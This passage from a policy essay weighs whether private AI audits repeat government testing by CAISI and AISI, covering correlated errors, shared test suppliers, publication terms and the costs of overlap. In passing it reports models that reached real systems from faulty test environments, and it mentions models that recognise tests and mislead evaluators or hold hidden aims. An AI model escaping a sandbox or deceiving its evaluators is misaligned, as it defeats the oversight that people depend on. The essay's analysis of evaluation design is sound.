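The table is weak evidence against the premise, because it shows that assessors have mostly asked different questions, not that they would disagree about the same one. It also contains nothing from CAISI, whose findings on American models are mostly secret, so CAISI may have repeated some private work exactly without outsiders knowing. To test the premise properly, an institute and a private auditor would have to publish results on the same claim about the same checkpoint.

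### What a second check adds

Even a second assessment that asks the same question can be worth having. Suppose two assessors each catch 60 per cent of the flaws in a model. If their misses are independent, both miss a given flaw with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so together they catch 84 per cent. If they miss exactly the same flaws, they still catch only 60 per cent, and the second assessment has found nothing new. For cases in between, let *r* be the correlation between their misses. The share they catch together is then

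0.84 − 0.24*r*,

which is 72 per cent when *r* is 0.5.

A second assessor adds more by examining something the first did not. If a company had 100 equally serious flaws, 50 in its model and 50 in its practices, a tester who caught 60 per cent of the model's flaws would find 30. A second tester of the model, just as good and fully independent, would find 12 of the remaining 20, for a total of 42. An auditor who examined only the company's practices, and also caught 60 per cent of the flaws there, would instead add 30, for a total of 60. Even an auditor who caught only a quarter of the flaws in the company's practices would add about as many as the second tester. Nobody knows how flaws are really divided between models and companies, but if both assessors caught 60 per cent, a second test of the model would find more than an audit only if over 71 of the 100 flaws were in the model.

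Government and private testers may miss the same hazards, partly because they may use the same questions. Scale AI and CAISI developed the DualChem chemistry test together, and Scale has already used it to test about 30 frontier models, according to FedScoop. If an institute and an auditor both relied on this test, both would miss any chemical hazard that its questions leave out.

Testers may also share a supplier. This summer Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their models had reached real systems from test environments set up by an outside firm. SC Media reported that the security firm Irregular later traced all its customers' disclosures to one faulty scenario, even though the two developers had commissioned separate tests. In OpenAI's case, the model had been told it had no internet access when it did, and the name of a fictional target happened to match a real website. SC Media's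 columnist recommends that testing contracts let customers find out later whether a fault affected their runs. Auditors and institutes that share tools also need to know whether a fault affected each other's results.

Separate teams also cannot read every transcript themselves. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out that evaluators are struggling to inspect all the records agents produce, and that the tools they use to do so also need evaluation. If both teams use the same AI model to read the transcripts, they may overlook the same things. The model being tested may also recognise the test and mislead both teams. An auditor who interviews engineers and reads configuration records is less likely to share these errors than a second tester with different prompts.

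### Private feedback and a published opinion

If a tester finds a way past a filter, the developer usually wants to fix it. Government testers have prompted many such repairs through private reports, and publishing the details before a repair would only help attackers. For such faults, audits would largely repeat what government testing already achieves.

Private feedback is less likely to work when the correction is expensive or unwelcome. If testers conclude that a developer should delay a launch by two months, or stop running agents on its own network until it can monitor them, its managers may have good commercial reasons to reject the advice. If the conclusion is public, customers can postpone a purchase, insurers can raise a premium, and legislators can ask why the company went ahead. A secret report probably couldn't create this pressure, although nobody has yet shown that an audit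 opinion would do so for a frontier developer.

Private assessors do not always publish much either. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on the summer pilot and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, the assessors could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Outsiders learned about as much from the pilot as from some of the institutes' work with OpenAI, though METR and Redwood expected more openness in future.

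How much private audits and government testing differ in effect depends more on the terms of publication than on who employs the assessor. Britain's AISI publishes results that developers dislike, while CAISI in the United States now works mostly through private feedback. A private auditor with a duty to publish would therefore add more in the United States than in Britain.

### Who should do what?

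Before anyone had tried embedded assessments, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine auditing systems in other industries, mostly American, in *Public vs Private Bodies*. These included aircraft certification, the cyber security of nuclear plants, the accounts of listed companies and the approval of medical software. For each system, the researchers asked who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

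Public bodies did more of the work when the information was sensitive, compliance was expensive to check, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. They also did more in markets with only a few large companies. In aviation, officials are heavily involved in collecting the evidence, judging it and judging the auditors. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only judge the auditors.

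Stein and colleagues concluded that public bodies should be directly involved in safety-critical evaluations of AI models, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. A private market under public oversight could more efficiently provide black-box tests and audits of governance and security, which other industries already know how to do. Under that division, most private audits would examine the company itself and would not repeat the institutes' most important work.

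This is a sensible starting point, but the evidence for it is limited. Stein and colleagues recorded who carried out the audits but didn't measure how well they worked. They assumed that a regime is effective largely when the auditor's characteristics suit the risks, but a country could have mistakenly given a job to officials for historical reasons. They also made a rough estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for AI audits. If CAISI spent its entire $10 million a year on staff at $200,000 each, it could employ 50 people and would have nothing left for computing.

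Brundage and colleagues give private auditors a larger role. They want an ecosystem of for-profit and non-profit auditors with deep access to both models and companies, working to government-approved standards. They do not want to rely entirely on governments for the necessary expertise, capacity and agility. Robert Trager of Oxford co-wrote both papers, which agree about public oversight and private audits of company practices. They differ mainly over who should examine a model's internals.

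Whether audits would repeat government testing probably depends on the risk. Testing whether a model can help someone make nerve agents requires secret knowledge and produces dangerous results, so officials should do it. Testing whether a model has hidden aims requires no state secrets, and METR and Apollo Research have years of experience with the problem. Recent practice has followed Brundage and colleagues more closely. Anthropic gives METR staff access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI is giving private assessors unreleased checkpoints.

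A third arrangement would have the government send private evaluators into AI developers. In September 2026 Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, proposed that the White House back third-party organisations to investigate incidents and continuously monitor developers from inside. He does not expect Congress to pass a law in time. Until it does, an official could call a developer's chief executive and ask for access, and the developer would probably comply to avoid trouble with the administration. The evaluators could not order changes, but they could alert an official who might intervene.

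Leicht argues that several parts of the government are competing to control AI policy, so expertise built up in one department could go to waste if another wins. An outside organisation could work for whichever department won. He also thinks that developers' safety teams would talk more freely to evaluators they know than to intelligence officers. He admits that this familiarity could make the evaluators too friendly, but he expects them to become more demanding once their access no longer depends on the developer.

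Leicht's plan could also put METR under the kind of political pressure that CAISI's staff already face. An evaluator that relies on a phone call from the White House for access has reason to avoid findings that would embarrass the White House. Leicht would prefer legislation, and access guaranteed by statute would protect evaluators' independence much better.

### The case for leaving it to government

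The case for relying on government alone is stronger than CAISI's present condition suggests. Officials have access to classified intelligence, and developers can't shop around for a lenient institute. A legislature could also give officials the power to demand documents and stop a release, while private auditors would need government backing to have similar powers. A developer examined only by the government would also share its secrets with fewer outsiders.

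Leicht objects that stationing officials permanently inside private companies would be too intrusive, and he cites the Chinese Communist Party's practice as a warning. The American government already stations officials at large banks and nuclear plants without controlling what the people there believe or publish. The objection is stronger against intelligence officers than against examiners with a narrow legal duty.

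A lack of capacity and independence is the more serious obstacle. Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* reports that CAISI has lost staff and that even OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Hatheway notes that CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, which is an awkward role for an examiner. More money would help with staffing, but would not protect CAISI's findings from a president who wanted to suppress them. Private auditors have different conflicts of interest. A developer's fees do not directly influence AISI, and a minister cannot dismiss METR's researchers. If a government body and a private auditor both examine the same developer, someone who wants to hide a serious fault has to influence two organisations with different weaknesses.

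Governments appear to want outside help. Jefferson Public Radio, citing the Finnish foreign ministry, reported that nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations. Their support doesn't show how much of the work each country wants to do itself.

### What overlap costs

Overlapping evaluations take up the time of the people who understand the systems best. If five outside teams each interview the same 20 engineers for two hours, the interviews take 200 hours of the engineers' time. Interviewing each engineer once with all five teams present would take 40 hours, but the teams would hear the same answers and lose some of their independence. Repeating tests also adds computing costs. Chen and colleagues report that several agents cost tens of thousands of dollars each to evaluate on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, not counting engineering work.

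OpenAI can bear these costs more easily than a new company can. Kimura, quoted in Fortune (2026), argued that demands for more monitoring, staff and review committees could create a "moat" around established developers. This is a good reason to exempt small developers from audits, as Illinois does, but not large ones.

Each additional outsider is also another possible source of leaks. If every organisation with access had a 2 per cent chance of leaking something important in a year, five organisations would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one leak between them (1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>). But adding assessors does not have to create more copies of those secrets. In the summer pilot, OpenAI escorted the researchers on site and issued them devices that never left the building.

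Two assessors may also contradict each other. If each wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe models, and their errors are independent, at least one will wrongly flag 19 per cent of them. A developer could delay a release over a false alarm, or quote whichever verdict it prefers. Readers can resolve a disagreement if both assessors publish what they tested and how, but not if one of the verdicts is classified.

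The most damaging competition may be for experts. Apollo alone has assigned six people to OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi. Specialists who repeat a test that AISI has already run well can't spend that time on a company that nobody has examined. Leicht thinks METR is the closest to a complete embedded evaluator and that Apollo is not quite there yet, which leaves very few teams for the developers to share. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, which could also spot when two of them plan to do the same work.

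Auditors could avoid much of the repetition by starting from the government's results. An auditor could ask the developer for CAISI's feedback, repeat a small sample of the tests, check that the developer fixed the problems CAISI found, and spend the remaining time on the developer's internal practices. In the United States, this would often be impossible at present because some of the government's assessments are classified, and a developer may not be free to show them to an auditor who lacks a security clearance. The auditor would then have to repeat the work or leave a gap in the report.
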